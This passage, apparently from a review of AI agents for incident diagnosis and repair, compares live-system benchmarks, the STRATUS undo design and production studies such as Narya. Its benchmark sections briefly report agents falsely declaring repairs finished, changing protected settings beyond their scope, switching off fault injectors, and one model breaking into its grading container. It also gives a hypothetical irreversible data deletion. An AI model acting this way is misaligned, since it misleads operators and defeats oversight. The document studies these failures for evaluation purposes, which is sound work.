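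In the other incident, the engineers' account again begins with a burst of incoming traffic, which exhausted the server's resources. This time the full system blamed heavy writing to disk and called the case resolved. The paper presents this as an example of clean closure. Specialists had assessed every claim under the winning hypothesis and found no important conflict, and the weaker alternatives were on record. But the coordinator's two alternatives concerned the processor and memory swapping (moving data from memory to disk), not a burst of traffic. The engineers' account may be wrong, as the developers acknowledge for all their reference accounts. If it is right, the record met the system's standard for completeness but omitted the cause. A reviewer who checked only the listed evidence would have approved the diagnosis. To catch the error, she would have had to ask what else could have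 caused the heavy writing.

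## Tests in which agents repair a live system

Offline tests measure whether an agent can identify the cause of a failure. To test whether it can also fix the failure, researchers give it write access to a running application, break the application on purpose, and check whether service recovers.

The application is usually a demonstration shop or booking site made of 10 to 50 small services. It runs on Kubernetes, software that starts programs across a group of machines and restarts them when they stop. A load generator sends simulated customer requests throughout the test, so a fault makes requests slow down or fail as it would in production. Another program injects the fault, ideally where the agent can't see it. The agent reads telemetry and then restarts programs, changes settings or rolls back releases. An automatic check then tests whether the service has recovered, and stricter checks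 also look for new damage. These tests rate only E1 on the evidence scale because no real customers depend on the service, but they show the effects of an agent's actions.

### One fault from alert to verdict

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair on Online Boutique, a demonstration shop with 11 services. At minute 62 of the run, while four other faults were active, the test program gave the checkout service a bad image tag, the label Kubernetes uses to choose which packaged version of a program to run. The benchmark started the agent every two minutes, and each time the agent could read the alerts that monitoring rules had raised. It had to work from these alerts, because nobody told it that anything had happened.

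Keep-agent combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules group alerts that name the same component into one incident, and a policy layer checks that each change stays within the permitted targets. In this run, the model read the alerts and a selection of logs and traces, named the service and what was wrong with it, and proposed a rollback, which ran at minute 65. A test of the checkout service's symptoms passed by minute 70 and was still passing at minute 72, when the test program removed the fault.

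To earn full credit for a fault, the agent must group at least one of its alerts into the matching incident, name the exact service and the artifact responsible (such as an image or a setting), and restore the service before the test program does. Each step is worth a third of the credit and counts only if the agent has completed the earlier ones. This fault earned full credit, as did only two others in the benchmark's main runs.

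In another run, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code faced the same kind of fault in a different shop. It also identified the affected service, but then tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the policy layer rejected. It reached the correct rollback at minute 52, but the test program removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect. An offline test that graded agents only on identifying the faulty service would have given both the same score.

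### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) tests diagnosis separately from repair by requiring the agent to submit a written diagnosis before it submits its repair. The benchmark has 90 problems. Clark, Su and colleagues tested STRATUS, an agent built for operations work, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. They also tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

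A language model grades each diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions about the component, the mechanism and the extent of the failure. To pass, a diagnosis must get at least seven right. A human expert agreed with 95 of 100 of the model's verdicts. Programs check the repair by testing that the fault is gone and that requests succeed again.

Each agent attempted every problem three times without background noise, which makes 270 runs. The published rates work out to these counts:

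| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, repaired | Right diagnosis, not repaired | Wrong diagnosis, repaired | Wrong diagnosis, not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 164 | 32 | 40 | 34 |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 148 | 18 | 64 | 40 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 144 | 45 | 28 | 53 |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 74 | 35 | 35 | 126 |

STRATUS with Sonnet repaired the service in 212 runs, more than any other agent, but its diagnosis was wrong in 64 of them. Its diagnosis was right in 61% of all runs and in 70% of those where the service recovered, so seeing a recovery should make an engineer only a little more confident in the diagnosis. For Claude Code, the figures were 73% and 80%. The gap that Gogleva and colleagues found in simulated gene networks therefore exists in software too.

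Some of the wrong diagnoses were only incomplete. A diagnosis that gets the component and mechanism right but misjudges the extent on all three questions scores six and fails. The agents could also revise their diagnoses after submitting them. Clark and colleagues saw agents apply a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom without understanding the cause, but also saw agents notice that the failure persisted and form a new hypothesis. STRATUS with Sonnet made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. In production, an engineer would probably have had to approve the first attempt based on the first explanation.

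The counts also give a rough estimate of how much a repair depends on its diagnosis. Claude Code's repairs succeeded 84% of the time when the diagnosis was right (q₁ in the earlier formula) and 54% when it was wrong (q₀). Codex's repairs succeeded 76% and 35% of the time, respectively. A correct diagnosis probably helps less than these gaps suggest, because some problems are easy both to diagnose and to repair.

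Scores fell sharply on unfamiliar failures. The benchmark takes 34 of its problems from two older live benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and adds 43 similar ones and 13 of new kinds. The share of runs with both a right diagnosis and a repair was:

| Agent and model | Older problems | Similar problems | New kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 71% | 28% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 59% | 18% |
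| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 58% | 61% | 15% |

Claude Code scored 49% on thirteen problems after Clark and colleagues added noise, which should make the problems harder. Thirteen problems are too few to estimate success rates precisely.

One of the new problems is a failing disk that returns occasional read errors. Across nine runs, no agent identified the mechanism, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy use or the application's error handling, and in the case study none suggested checking the disk. This mistake is serious because a developer could spend days improving error handling on a machine that needs a new drive.

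Another kind is the metastable failure, in which a service stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone. In one problem, the application waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retries up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes every call time out at once, and the retries then keep the service overloaded after the shortage ends. These problems combine a trigger, such as the retry setting, with a constraint, such as a cap on processor time. The agents usually found the trigger but never explained how the two worked together. They still sometimes restored service by correcting the setting and restarting, which cleared the backlog of retries.

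The most common error was settling on the first plausible abnormality. In one problem, a database had the wrong password, so the service that depended on the database kept crashing. Agents often blamed a low memory limit, although they had seen a basic network connection to the database succeed while the application's own connection failed. That pattern fits a rejected password much better than a memory shortage. One agent listed the password command as a possible cause several times and still blamed memory.

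Diagnosis scores fell for every agent when Clark and colleagues added noise by injecting two harmless disturbances every five minutes, such as a program that crashed and restarted. The three strongest agents lost about ten points each. Claude Code's repair rate stayed at about 76%, even though its explanations became less reliable.

### Faults that agents find but don't fix

SREGym starts a new episode for each problem. SRE-Marathon, which appeared in September 2026, instead injects about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at a time and sometimes as many as eleven. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes. Tian and colleagues drew the faults from a catalogue of 700, which includes code bugs, bad configuration and network failures, and based the proportions on a study of severe incidents at a large cloud service. They ran ten methods on three applications. Nine of the methods need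 a language model, and for these they used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model.

They report results by stage, not by type of fault. This table shows a selection, with Kimi K2.5 as the model except for Runbook, which has none:

| Method | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired | User harm, compared with no action | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 78% | 49% | 1.7% | 92% | 41.3 |
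| Runbook (fixed rules) | 66% | 36% | 2.4% | 111% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT | 77% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 25.6 |
| ReAct | 69% | 8% | 0.6% | 87% | 25.4 |
| RAG | 43% | 40% | 0% | 151% | 23.5 |
| Claude Code | 38% | 5% | 0% | 103% | 13.4 |
| Codex | 23% | 4% | 1.1% | 132% | 8.1 |

Almost none of the best score, 41.3, came from repairing faults. A method that grouped and located every fault but fixed none would score 66.7. Runbook, which maps each type of alert to an action, such as a rollback when errors rise, beat every language-model method except Keep-agent with Kimi. Keep-agent also relies on fixed rules to group alerts.

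The schedule partly explains the near-total failure to repair faults. An agent starts every two minutes and may have only four minutes before a fault disappears, so it can't investigate for long. When Tian and colleagues gave ReAct only five faults and left them in place until the end of the run, it repaired half of them. With ten, it repaired 18%. These shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference. But a crowded schedule is a reasonable model of incidents in which one outage sets off others and an engineer has little time to review anything.

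For most methods, more than half of the actions were on a service that had an active fault but applied the wrong remedy. Of ReAct's 46 actions, 44 were on faults that it never repaired. Keep-agent located 34% of faults and then did nothing about them. As the load grew, ReAct went from about 4 incident reports per start to more than 35, but it still rarely acted.

The user-harm column compares slow and failed requests during the agent's run with those in a run where nobody intervened, so 100% means the agent made no difference. The measure seems to vary a lot by chance. ORBIT never changed the system but scored 93%, and OpsMem scored 124% after making only five changes in three runs. RAG, which makes one plan from a selection of telemetry each time it starts, apparently left users 51% worse off than doing nothing. Tian and colleagues used a single no-action recording for each comparison, so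 RAG's result is a reason to measure harm more carefully but not yet good evidence that its repairs caused the extra harm.

Neither model is close to the frontier. A diagnosis that names the right cause in unexpected words scores zero, so the low scores for locating causes may understate how often the agents found the right one, but the repair scores don't depend on wording.

### Recoveries that fail a second check

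*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) tested stronger models and checked their repairs more strictly. The benchmark has 20 tasks on three applications: a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, the business software ERPNext and the online shop Saleor. Ten models from five companies each had an hour per attempt and could make only certain changes. Three attempts at every available reasoning setting produced 3,000 episodes in total.

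A repair has to pass two gates. The outcome gate measures errors, response times and completed requests for three minutes after the agent stops. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

Averaged over reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 44%. The other seven models passed between 26% and 39%. The paper gives its best single result as 64.3% in the abstract and 65% in the conclusion, but the per-task results for that model and setting total 36 passes in 60 attempts, or 60%.

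Pass rates varied widely by task. Agents passed 77% of episodes in which a bad cache setting slowed down logins and messages, but only 2 of 150 in which a fault split the component that keeps messages in order. The pass rate was 48% on tasks with one cause and 31% on tasks with several. In 595 episodes with several causes, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair. Only 15 of these episodes passed, but the agent declared the work finished in 549 of them.

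In 990 of the 3,000 episodes, the service met its targets but the repair failed the safety gate. A test that looked only at recovery would have passed 71% of episodes instead of 38%. Some of those repairs were lost at the next restart, and others changed things the agent had no permission to change, such as protected database settings. These figures are approximate because the paper's failure analysis covers 1,948 failures, while its gate verdicts imply 1,861.

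Agents carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 episodes but still failed 672 of them. In about half of those failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, often because it hadn't cleared the backlog or duplicate records left by the fault. In most of the rest, the repair broke a safety rule. For example, some agents raised the limit on database connections to a good value but later raised it past the permitted maximum.

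Agents that made no further changes after completing the repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should verify the fix under load and leave it alone. This is probably good advice, although an agent may keep making changes because it detects that something is still wrong.

Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per episode more than doubled.

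Fu and colleagues also showed that a quick check can mislead an agent. In one version of a task, an outside process restored the database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported that it had resolved the fault in 11 of 17 episodes, each time after a test write that succeeded just before the fault returned. The agent's statement that "the test write succeeded" was true, and an engineer reading it would have had no reason to doubt the repair. A useful outcome check has to run longer than the fault takes to return.

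A live test also has to measure the service itself, and its scores are less reliable if agents can pass by taking shortcuts. According to Clark and colleagues, a loop that only restarts programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because the restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect. They add that agents in ITBench and AIOpsLab can find the program that injects the fault and switch it off. In an early version of Incident-Arena, whose tasks had incomplete submission rules, Claude Opus 5 broke into the container that graded it.

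Fu and colleagues cite two other benchmarks, R2Act and DBA-Bench. On R2Act, models proposed an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly, a wider gap between diagnosis and repair than on SREGym. On DBA-Bench, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. The three larger tests compare agents only with one another and with fixed rules, not with people.

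### Why the three scores can't be ranked

The best results on the three benchmarks are 60.7%, 41.3 and 64.3%, but they measure different things.

| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon | Incident-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Usually one per problem | About six active at once | One to three per task |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
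| Time available | 30 minutes | 4 to 12 minutes per fault | One hour |
| Needed for full credit | Right diagnosis and recovery | Alerts grouped, cause located, fault repaired | Lasting recovery within the permitted changes |
| Partial credit | No | A third for each stage | No |
| Best result | 60.7% | 41.3 out of 100 | 64.3% |

The method that located every fault in SRE-Marathon but repaired none would score 66.7 there and zero on Incident-Arena, where even the best result is below 66.7. An agent can pass Incident-Arena without explaining anything, because Fu and colleagues found no reliable way to grade explanations and left them out of the scoring. SREGym describes no check after a restart, so some repairs that passed there might have failed Incident-Arena's safety gate.

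Codex was tested on all three benchmarks. It scored 53% on SREGym with GPT-5.4, 20 out of 100 on SRE-Marathon with GPT-5.6 Luna and 59% on Incident-Arena with GPT-6 Astra. These scores are weak evidence of progress because the model, the tasks and the scoring changed each time. Comparisons within one benchmark are much safer, such as Claude Code against STRATUS on SREGym with the same model.

Neither SREGym nor Incident-Arena includes false alarms, where the agent should leave the system alone. According to Fu and colleagues, ORCA-bench has 195 such cases, but it uses recorded telemetry, so its agents can't damage a healthy service.

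### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

An agent that will sometimes choose the wrong repair is safer if it can undo that repair. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system of several agents, with a fixed control program that selects which one runs next. One agent detects the failure and another diagnoses it, both with read-only access to the system under repair. A third, the mitigation agent, can change that system, and a fourth undoes its changes.

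The mitigation agent works in transactions, a database term for groups of operations that either all take effect or are all reversed. In the payment incident, a transaction might raise the memory limit and restart the payment service. STRATUS then checks whether the alerts have cleared, whether the system's components are healthy and whether requests succeed. If the checks fail, the undo agent restores the old memory limit so that the mitigation agent can try something else, such as rolling back the release, without the first attempt still in place.

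Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression. Let μ(s) be the severity of the failure in state s, as the checks measure it. A transaction starts in state s₀ and its commands lead to s₁. STRATUS keeps the result only if μ(s₁) ≤ μ(s₀), and otherwise returns to s₀. The severity at the end of a transaction is therefore never higher than at the start, and the same holds for any number of transactions in a row:

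μ(sₙ) ≤ μ(sₙ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ μ(s₀)

The proof needs three assumptions. Only one agent may write at a time, so that nothing else alters the state during the transaction. The undo must restore s₀. The risk must also be bounded, so STRATUS limits how many commands a transaction may contain before the checks run.

Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems on AIOpsLab and ITBench as earlier agents. That result is harder to interpret because ITBench is vulnerable to restart loops, but results on SREGym give it some support. With the same model, STRATUS repaired 79% of SREGym's problems and Claude Code repaired 76%. Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's ability to undo and retry. Several people worked on both papers, so the SREGym results aren't fully independent evidence.

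The advantage disappeared when Clark and colleagues added noise. STRATUS's repair rate fell to 61%, while Claude Code's stayed at 76%. STRATUS often ran out of time, which left it less opportunity to try another repair after undoing a bad one. Its average number of attempts after a wrong diagnosis dropped from 3.8 to 1.6.

The guarantee also covers only the end of each transaction, so service can get worse before then. An agent that makes four attempts can cause four short outages and still satisfy the inequality every time. SRE-Marathon's measure of user harm would count those outages because it adds up slow and failed requests over the whole run.

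*AOI* (2026), which describes a rival system, criticises STRATUS for tying its reasoning too closely to its execution. AOI has one component that reasons but can't run commands, another that can only read, and a third that executes only commands from an approved list. This would prevent more accidents than an undo could, but it would also rule out some useful repairs. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, treats STRATUS's guarantee as a form of rollback and notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

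### When an action can't be undone

Suppose the payment database has run out of disk space and can't record new payments. An agent finds a large storage volume that looks like old logs and deletes it. The volume held the only copy of last year's refund records.

The assumption that an undo restores the system's earlier state fails for a deleted volume. The undo agent can create a new volume with the same name and size, but it will be empty. Kubernetes will report that the volume exists, so a check of the system's configuration could pass even though the data is missing.

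STRATUS might never trigger its undo. With the disk space free, payments go through again, the alert clears and every component looks healthy. Severity has fallen, so STRATUS keeps the transaction. The loss is discovered only when a customer asks about a refund, perhaps weeks later. The inequality still holds, because μ counts only what the checks measure and none of them covered the refund records. Incident-Arena's safety gate does check protected data, but someone had to choose that data in advance.

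Bounded risk, which limits a transaction to a few commands, doesn't help here either, because the first command does all the damage. The limit is useful when each command does a little damage, as with restarting servers one by one.

The single-writer assumption is the weakest in production, because a lock on the agents doesn't stop anyone else from changing the system. Suppose an agent raises the number of payment servers from 10 to 14, and two minutes later an engineer raises it to 20 for a sale. If the agent's checks then fail and it restores the number to 10, it undoes the engineer's change as well as its own. Customers' orders also change the database, so if the agent had copied the database before its repair and restored the copy five minutes later, a shop taking 40 orders a minute would lose 200 orders.

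Even a restart that looks harmless can't be fully undone. Restarting a payment service, for example, clears the memory that would have shown whether its cache was growing, so the service may recover while the best evidence for the diagnosis is lost. Saving a memory snapshot first would keep that evidence, if the restart can be delayed that long.

The agent also relies on its readings of the system to decide whether to undo a change. Attackers can manipulate telemetry, so an agent with write access must treat all of it as untrusted.

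A company can make many actions reversible before an agent needs them. It can let the agent detach a volume instead of deleting it, stop a program instead of removing it, and record every setting before a change. It should also test these reversals, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work. The undo should check whether anyone else has since changed the same setting, and stop if they have.

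Some actions will remain irreversible, including deleting the only copy of data, discarding queued messages and sending money or email. The agent should need a person's approval for these, and that person has to check the diagnosis as well as the command. Before an engineer approves deleting a storage volume, she needs to know what is on it, and she would learn more by looking at its contents than by reading the agent's explanation of why the disk is full.

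## Published studies of agents in production

Companies that run operations agents on real services should provide better evidence about them than test systems, which have no customers. Companies that have published results mostly report how often engineers used an agent and how often its diagnosis was judged correct. A few also report faster recovery, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the agent caused. The strongest evidence that automated actions helped a production service comes from Narya, a Microsoft system from 2020 that has no language model and writes no explanations.

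### The 22 systems in the audit

In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, 14 of 22 language-model systems only advise, six investigate with read-only access, and two can make changes. Neither of those two has a controlled production outcome. The researchers searched academic libraries and preprint servers up to August 2026 and followed citations in both directions. They accepted peer-reviewed papers and preprints that describe a method or an industrial system in enough detail, and excluded claims that appear only in marketing. Each system also needed a tested task that showed which stage of incident handling it covered and how much authority it had. The researchers graded authority by the strongest behaviour tested, regardless of what the designers intended.

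These rules exclude advertising, but also much of what companies run, including Azure SRE Agent, AWS DevOps Agent, Bits AI SRE and Google's AI Operator. Azure's agent in Autonomous mode and Google's agent on minor incidents would both belong with the two systems that write, so the audit probably understates how much authority deployed agents have.

The list also leans towards older systems. Thirteen of the 22 papers date from 2023 or 2024 and only one from 2026, so most of the systems were tested with models that are now well out of date. Fourteen of the 22 papers describe agents that only advise, but because the list is curated, that proportion can't be used to estimate the share among all agents.

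Twelve of the 22 have evidence from a deployment or a user study (grade E3), but that evidence can be weaker than the grade implies. For example, Microsoft reported deploying FLASH, which diagnoses recurring incidents, and evaluated it on 250 production incidents. In that evaluation, FLASH's tools returned prepared outputs instead of querying live systems.

### RCACopilot and RCAgent

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) describes Microsoft's RCACopilot, which predates agents that choose their own queries. RCACopilot matches each incident to a handler, a diagnostic routine for that type of alert. The handler collects the relevant data, and a language model then predicts the category of the cause and explains it.

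The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) notes two limits: engineers have to write the handlers by hand, and the model predicts a general category instead of a precise cause. In the payment incident, "memory exhaustion" would be the right category, but a developer couldn't tell from it that the cache needs a limit.

Alibaba Cloud built RCAgent into one of its workflows. The agent chooses its own queries instead of following a fixed routine, and it runs on models the company hosts itself, which keeps incident data private. It returns a cause, a solution, the evidence and the team responsible. Zhao and colleagues grade it E3.

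### OpenDerisk's 60,000 runs a day

The largest usage figure comes from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. *OpenDerisk* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 daily users and over 60,000 diagnostic runs a day. That is about 20 runs per user, so each run can't correspond to a separate outage. In the paper's main example, an agent checks a monitoring curve after an alert to decide whether the error rate is getting worse or recovering. An engineer could request that check several times in one incident. The usage figure shows that people find the system useful enough to keep using it, but it doesn't measure how often the diagnoses are right.

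A one-month trial gives better evidence about accuracy. Ant Group deployed an agent that diagnoses failures from traces, and 1,743 developers checked its results in over 6,000 cases. It found the correct root cause in more than 80% of them, which was the target. At 60,000 runs a day, these cases are about 0.3% of a month's runs. If developers chose which cases to rate, the sample may contain too many with an obvious answer.

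Ant Group also compared three designs on a mixture of OpenRCA failures and its own past cases, with people grading the answers out of 100. Using one in-house model, a single agent scored 39, an agent that followed fixed stages scored 58, and a supervisor with specialist agents scored 76. With another model, the supervisor and specialists took 22 minutes, compared with 6 for the single agent. If engineers waited for the answer before acting, the extra 16 minutes alone would exceed a quarter's allowed downtime for a service limited to 13 minutes.

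The longer investigation didn't always produce a better report. According to the assessment of a case about an invalid membership status, the specialists' report contained too much information, while the staged agent's report directly supported a solution.

### What counts as an accurate diagnosis

Lenovo's OpsAgent processed 10,492 incidents in 53 days. *OpsAgent* (2025) reports 97% accuracy on a subset of them. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it named the right component and reason, as verified through a mitigation that engineers confirmed. This check is reasonable but not strict, because a mitigation can work even when the diagnosis is wrong.

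The paper also compares the agent's 126 seconds to diagnose an incident with the roughly 2.5 hours three experienced engineers took to resolve one, which is a longer task. According to the paper, even the wrong diagnoses gave engineers useful evidence and plausible hypotheses. That may be true, but a plausible wrong hypothesis can also delay them.

On alerts from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform, *LogPilot* (2025) reports that its system improved on earlier methods by 50.34% in how useful people found its summaries of the cause, and by 54.79% in how often it identified the exact location of the fault. If these are relative gains, the second could mean a rise from 20% to 31% or from 60% to 93%, and an engineer could rely on an agent far more at 93% than at 31%. The system takes less than a minute and costs about 7 cents per alert, which is cheap enough to run it on every alert even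 if many of its answers are wrong.

Accuracy also depends on how much of the explanation has to be right. Zhao and colleagues report that on OpenRCA 2.0, an offline test of diagnosis, agents named a correct service in 76.0% of cases, gave a verified path from cause to symptom in 61.5%, and gave the complete set of root causes in only 20.7%. A company that reports 80% accuracy could be using any of these standards.

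### Reports of faster recovery

*Bian Que* (2026) describes an agent system for running online services and compares the month before the system's introduction with the six months after. Alerts fell to a quarter of their previous number, the agent diagnosed the remaining alerts with 80% accuracy, and the mean time to recovery fell by more than half.

These are large improvements, but a single month is a poor baseline. If the company introduced the agent after an unusually bad month, recovery would probably have become faster anyway. The fall in alerts also changes which incidents go into the average. Removing trivial alerts, which are quick to close, would raise the average recovery time, while removing alerts that nobody hurried to close would lower it.

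Most of the wrong diagnoses occurred because the agent had too little information about newly deployed services. A company could therefore require a person to check the diagnosis for any service only a few months old.

*Diviner* (2026), on an agent for large-scale infrastructure, reports that the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% lower (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). The interval accounts for chance variation but not other differences between the incidents compared. Engineers' effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%.

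The agent's diagnoses were exactly right 45% of the time and pointed in a useful direction 60% of the time. If all incidents were alike and the agent helped only when its direction was useful, it would have had to shorten those incidents by about 87% (0.52/0.60) to produce the overall 52% reduction. That seems implausibly large, since the measured time also includes coordination and recovery. This is only a rough check because the accuracy and time figures may come from different sets of incidents, but it suggests that the diagnoses don't explain the whole gain.

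An earlier start may explain some of the saving. The agent's own alerts start an investigation roughly half an hour before the incident reaches the threshold for alerting engineers. The agent typically takes 7 minutes to form a first useful hypothesis and 15 to reach a conclusion, so its report can be ready when engineers are alerted. An ordinary script that collected the right graphs half an hour early might achieve part of this saving.

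| Study | Judged accuracy | What the time figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | Over 80% in one month's trial | 22 minutes per diagnosis in an offline test |
| *OpsAgent* | 97% on a subset of incidents | 126 seconds for the agent, compared with 2.5 hours for engineers to resolve an incident |
| *LogPilot* | 54.79% better than earlier methods at exact location | Under a minute per alert |
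| *Bian Que* | 80% | Mean time to recovery, over 50% lower |
| *Diviner* | 45% exact, 60% useful direction | Detection to mitigation, about 52% lower |

The two studies that report faster recovery have lower accuracy figures than *OpsAgent*. Each study used its own method to judge accuracy, so a company can't use the accuracy column to predict the effect on recovery. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant.

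### More evidence or better reasoning

Zhao and colleagues find that agents gain mainly from gathering evidence, but they base this on one 2024 study by Roy and colleagues, so it may be less true of current models. The finding does fit Lenovo's experience, where the agent was more accurate in production than on OpenRCA. *OpsAgent* attributes the difference to the richer context, such as alert information, that comes with a real incident.

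Bayes' rule shows why missing telemetry limits even a very good reasoner. For two possible causes A and B and evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

In the earlier choice between too few servers and an overloaded database, busy workers, queued calls and retries are about as likely under either cause. The last fraction is therefore close to 1, and odds that start even stay even however many of these graphs the agent reads. But if processor use is low, which is nine times as likely when the database is at fault, the odds become nine to one in favor of the database. A company in this position would gain more from recording processor use than from buying a better model.

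An agent without that measurement should request it or report that the evidence fits both causes. Tran and colleagues found that models often invent a plausible cause instead.

Gaps in telemetry can also bias a diagnosis. If the payment service records 200 metrics and the database records three, an agent will find more abnormal readings in the payment service even when the database is at fault. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend marking missing observations. They also propose a ledger that records which hypothesis each query was meant to test and whether the data returned was complete. An engineer could then tell whether the database had no errors or its errors weren't being recorded.

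An agent with access to evidence also needs to know what to look for. Flow-of-Action guides an agent with standard operating procedures. In a test with injected faults, it located 64.01% of them, compared with 35.50% for an agent without the procedures. Some of what looks like better reasoning may therefore come from procedures that experts wrote.

Evidence also has to be easy to check. During serious outages, engineers hesitated to act on summaries from Log-Insight, a system that diagnoses incidents from logs. According to *Log-Insight* (2026), each report now lists the exact figures behind every hypothesis, and an engineer can verify them in under 30 seconds. In one example, a host address appears in 15.3% of error logs and in no success logs. That is good evidence that something is wrong with the host, but the other 84.7% of error logs don't mention it, so an engineer who confirmed the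 figure and removed the host might still leave most of the outage unresolved.

### How Narya chose its actions

Narya acts without a root-cause explanation. It protects the physical machines, or hosts, that run customers' virtual machines (VMs) on Azure. In *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) give the example of a host that had a predicted 70% chance of failing. Nobody acted on the prediction, and the host crashed 31 hours later with 17 VMs on it. The control software tried a restart, which failed, and recreated the VMs elsewhere 74 minutes after the crash. The offline diagnosis, a suspected disk fault, was finished about five hours after the crash. According to *Deoxys* (2024), which describes another system for choosing such actions, finding the root cause can take hours or even days, so the action has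 to be chosen first.

Narya predicts host failures using 51 rules written by experts and a machine-learning model. One rule flags a host if its processor reports two internal errors within 30 days. The model uses signals such as disk read errors to estimate each host's chance of failing within the next seven days. About 79% of the flagged hosts had the suspected fault, and Narya caught about 51% of the failures it was meant to predict. The model's median warning time was 2.4 days.

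Narya then selects from a short list of responses:

- do nothing, as a baseline;
- avoid placing new VMs on the host, or block them completely;
- move running VMs to other hosts with almost no interruption (live migration);
- reload the host's operating system while preserving the VMs;
- disconnect the VMs and restart them on healthy hosts;
- shut the host down and send it for diagnosis.

Engineers combined these into a few fixed plans. One plan blocks new VMs, tries live migration and sends the host for diagnosis after a week. Another has the same first two steps but returns the host to service at the end.

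The engineers couldn't tell in advance which plan was best for each type of warning, so they tested the plans against each other. A formula assigns each host to a plan based on the host's identifier and the experiment's name. The assignment is effectively random, but a host flagged twice gets the same plan both times. If the plan changed, damage from the first could show up in the results of the second.

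Narya counts VM interruptions from the moment it selects a plan, even if the plan takes days to carry out. It includes interruptions on the hosts that receive the migrated VMs, so a plan can't look good by moving the trouble elsewhere. The overall measure is the annual interruption rate:

AIR = (interruptions / total VM running time in days) × 365 × 100

This rate is the number of interruptions per 100 VMs per year. If 10,000 VMs run for 30 days with 50 interruptions, the rate is about 6.

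In a plain A/B test, each plan keeps its share of hosts until the difference is statistically significant. Reaching significance took a median of 29.5 days in the experiments that finished, and some hosts received a worse plan in the meantime. Narya can instead use a bandit, which shifts hosts towards the better plan as results come in but keeps trying the others. Levy and colleagues estimate that over two months, bandits would have led to 14.4% fewer interruptions than A/B tests.

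### What fifteen months in production showed

In March 2020, Narya reduced VM interruptions from the hardware failures it targeted by an estimated 26.2%, compared with the fixed policy it replaced. Always using the best available plan would have reduced them by 35.4%. Narya had been in production for fifteen months when the paper appeared, and the monthly reductions reported for January to August 2020 were mostly between 20% and 40%.

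The 26.2% is a fleet-wide estimate calculated from comparisons between groups of hosts. In some cases, the experiment had already ended and Narya was using the winning plan everywhere, so the estimate presumably relies on how the old plan had performed earlier. This can distort the estimate. In July, a firmware change caused one rule to flag many healthy hosts, which would have made the old policy look much worse and inflated Narya's savings. Levy and colleagues published a corrected figure for July because they would probably have fixed the old policy if they had still been using it.

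The individual experiments show that experts often guess wrong about what an action will do. Of the hosts studied with a certain disk-controller error, 85% failed within a week. The engineers expected live migration to save many VMs, but most hosts failed too quickly or had disks too damaged for it. The plan still reduced interruptions by about 28%, mostly because it kept new VMs off failing hosts. The engineers later had Narya try reloading the operating system for the same error, which worked on none of the 51 hosts. The diagnosis in both experiments was a failing disk, so a better explanation of the fault wouldn't have helped the engineers choose between the plans.

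The best action can also change without anyone knowing why. At first, doing nothing about one type of timeout seemed better than migrating the VMs. In late March 2020, migration became consistently better, and the bandit algorithm switched to it. An agent that relied on incident history from February would have made the wrong choice in April.

The small set of actions made these measurements possible. If Narya had flagged 3,000 similar hosts and divided them evenly among four plans, it would have tried each plan on 750 hosts. If an agent had instead written 300 different commands of its own, each would have been tried on about ten hosts, too few to show which worked. Software could also count the interruptions automatically, so nobody had to judge whether an action had helped. Because engineers had chosen the plans beforehand and limited how many hosts could be blocked at once, assigning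 the plans experimentally was an acceptable risk.

The system still needed supervision. Outdated rules sometimes flagged many hosts within a short time, and the interruption count didn't include all harm to customers, so the engineers also monitored support tickets. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* claims that a successor, operational since 2024, reduced reboots by more than 36%, but this is a company announcement, which is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

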